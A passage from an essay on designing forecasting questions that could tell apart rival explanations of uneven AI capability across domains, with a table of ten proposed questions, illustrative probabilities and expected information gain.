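Ideally, a forecasting question should compare two tasks that differ in only one factor. Law and mathematics differ in checkability, amount of recorded text, task length and spending, so several explanations could account for a gap between them. A better comparison gives an agent the same software project twice, once with the tests and once without. Some existing benchmarks don't allow this kind of comparison. For example, Epoch AI includes an open mathematical problem in its FrontierMath collection only if a computer can check the solution, so the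 collection has no uncheckable problems to compare against.

Questions should be about the gap between two domains, because general progress raises scores in both. Near the top of the scale, however, a gap measured in percentage points can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on hard mathematics and 64% on chess puzzles, a gap of 19 points. If a later model scored 98% and 95%, the gap would be only 3 points, but for both models the odds of success would be between 2.5 and 3 times as high in mathematics as in chess. Measuring the gap as a ratio of odds avoids counting it as closed merely because both scores are near 100%.

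Researchers should fix the effort spent on each domain, as Positronic did when it trained four robot models on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. If they can't, they should measure it, and question writers should at least state the budget for each attempt and record public signs of spending beforehand.

Someone also has to decide the answer to each question. A leaderboard can settle some questions with little effort, but judging research taste takes people, and they may disagree. Thomas Bloom, who helped Epoch AI choose its open problems, says that mathematicians' tastes differ widely, even on the project's own editorial board. A question on taste should therefore name several blind reviewers and state how to combine their verdicts. It should also say how to resolve the question if nobody runs the test. If that counted as a no, pessimistic forecasters could score well just because the test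 wasn't funded.

Contaminated tests are another danger. Question writers can avoid them by asking about future events, as ForecastBench does, or by using unpublished problems that no developer has seen.

Benchmarks also change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, changes regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that its question about the best score would resolve at 33% or higher even if models did worse on later sets, so an unusually easy set can raise the answer but a hard one can't lower it. A question should name the version that counts, and its organizers should run the old version alongside any new one.

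Finally, the threshold should fall between the rival forecasts, and the test should be large enough to tell them apart. In the laboratory trial with beginners, AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial that noisy would produce a ratio of 1.5 or more about 10% of the time if the true ratio were 1, and about 81% of the time if it were 2. So even someone who knew the true effect could not forecast the result much more confidently than that.

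### Ten questions

No single question can tell all the explanations apart. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is emerging. The table applies that idea to uneven capability.

The probabilities are the author's illustrations, and no proponent of these explanations has endorsed the numbers. Each probability is conditional on someone running the test. The last column gives the expected information gain in bits.

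| Yes if | Source and latest result | End of | Verifiability | Data | Tacit | Horizon | Effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof languages:** models prove at least 80% as many of 100 new theorems in a little-used proof language as in Lean | Independent team; no comparable score yet | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| **Unchecked proofs:** at least 5 of 50 random OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code contain an error or serious gap | Lean specialists; OpenAI has withdrawn 3 of 722 | 2027 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
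| **Hidden tests:** on 20 month-long software projects, agents that can run the tests succeed at least 30 points more often than agents that can't | METR or a similar group; METR's horizon is about a work week | 2028 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| **Office software and chess:** the model that leads OSWorld 2.0 has at least twice the odds of success there as on Epoch AI's chess puzzles | Both benchmarks; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and 64% | 2027 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
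| **Fiction:** expert readers choose a general model's passages over professionals' at least half the time, without fine-tuning | Repeat of the 2025 blind test; about one in nine | 2027 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| **Beginners at the bench:** AI makes success on a typical task at least 1.5 times as likely | Repeat of the Active Site trial; 1.42 times | 2028 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
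| **Robot picking:** a model reaches half the throughput of a person controlling the same arm | Positronic's PhAIL test; 13.8% | 2027 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| **More recordings:** going from 10 to 100 times as many recordings cuts a robot's failures by at least 15% | Independent laboratory; no result yet | 2028 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| **Forecasting:** the best AI system beats professionals on the same questions over a full quarter | Metaculus; professionals led in May 2026 | 2027 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
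| **Research papers:** blind reviewers rate the AI's paper at least as high as the human one on the same question in half of 20 pairs | Repeat of the Kirgis experiment; scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 | 2028 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.20 |

The hidden-tests question isolates the effect of checking, since the project, its length and the training data are the same in both versions. It tests the verifiability explanation only if defenders accept that the explanation covers checks an agent uses while working, as Ryan Greenblatt's account does, and not only rewards during training. Timing one person on each of the 20 projects would cost at least $160,000 at METR's rates.

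Nobody can find two domains that differ only in spending, so this question compares office software with chess. Office software has the customers to attract spending, while chess has better ways to check performance, more recorded games and shorter tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at both. If office software improves more from here, spending is the most likely reason. The tacit-knowledge explanation doesn't favor either domain, because chess players can't fully explain their intuition either.

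The two languages in the proof-language question are both checked by computer and have tasks of roughly equal length, but they differ in the amount of recorded work. They also differ in commercial interest, since laboratories have more reason to train on Lean. A no would therefore support the data and money explanations equally. The time horizon explanation gives the picking question a high probability because each item takes a person only a few seconds.

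An important question can do little to tell the explanations apart. One example is whether a randomized trial will show by the end of 2028 that AI advice reduces treatment failures, which matters far more to patients than any chess score. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, in the order of the table's columns, this question would provide about 0.05 bits of information, a quarter as much as the chess question.

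### What forecasters already ask, and what 2026 has answered

Existing surveys include some of these questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* included questions on the best scores on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has forecast METR's 80% time horizon, and the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses its question on the share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles. According to Good Judgment, the panel was also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench.

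Each of these questions is about the level of capability in one domain. Subtracting one median forecast from another doesn't give a forecast of the gap, because it ignores whether forecasters expect the two domains to rise together. Metaculus hosts conditional pairs that the institute wrote, but they are about AI's risk to humanity, not uneven capability.

Of the ten proposed questions, the one on forecasting is the most similar to an existing test. Metaculus has compared AI systems with its professional forecasters on shared questions in four quarterly tournaments and a continuing leaderboard. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals won every quarter by a large margin and still beat individual AI systems in May 2026.

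Differences in wording can make similar questions hard to compare. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that Metaculus' question about a household robot, which forecasters expected in mid-2032, specifies many details missing from the expert panel's description of slow progress.

Events in 2026 have already answered some questions of this kind:

- **Millennium problems.** Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI and Levent Alpöge have since claimed two. This does little to separate verifiability from data abundance, because one proof began in prose and the other exists only in Lean.
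- **Forecasting.** The AI victory in the Metaculus Cup counts against the tacit-knowledge explanation, though the contest with professionals remains open.
- **Chess.** Commercial effort gave little reason to expect this year's rapid gains on Epoch AI's puzzles, unless developers had quietly trained on chess.

Probabilities assigned to these results now shouldn't count as evidence, because the forecaster already knows the answers. The results are more useful for practice. If someone can't work out what their explanation would have implied about chess in 2025, they probably can't use it to predict much about 2027 either.

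### How far the answers could take anyone

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is right, but the explanations overlap. Suppose verifiability and commercial effort both matter, and the questions on hidden tests and on office software and chess both resolve yes. If each of the five explanations started at 20%, commercial effort would end at 38%, verifiability at 28% and tacit knowledge at 23%. Tacit knowledge would gain only because it made no strong prediction about chess. Now add a sixth option that combines verifiability and effort and gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If all six options started equal, the combination would end at 53%. Forecasters should therefore write down the plausible combinations in advance, as well as the pure explanations.

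The probabilities also have to come from people who hold the views, before any results arrive. Ordinary surveys don't recruit people by view. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 came from the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so the survey didn't select them for their views on uneven capability. Adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together, suits the task better. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, applies it to a dispute in psychology.

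*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Someone who thinks verifiability explains uneven AI capability could do this with a chain of steps written by someone who favors tacit knowledge, and the two could find the step where their probabilities differ.

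A few results would shift a forecaster's beliefs without settling which explanation is right. Suppose readers still prefer human fiction at the end of 2027, agents with tests do much better than agents without them, and reviewers still prefer human research papers. All three results are likely if the verifiability explanation is right. Someone who began with 20% on each explanation would end with 64% on verifiability and 24% on tacit knowledge.

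Even that is too confident if the results aren't independent. A general slowdown in AI could hold back both fiction and research papers, and the reader would be counting one cause twice. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem with its questions on AI risk and admitted that it didn't know how strongly they were correlated. Organizers could reduce the problem by asking forecasters for the probability of each combination of answers, though two yes-or-no questions have four combinations and ten have 1,024.
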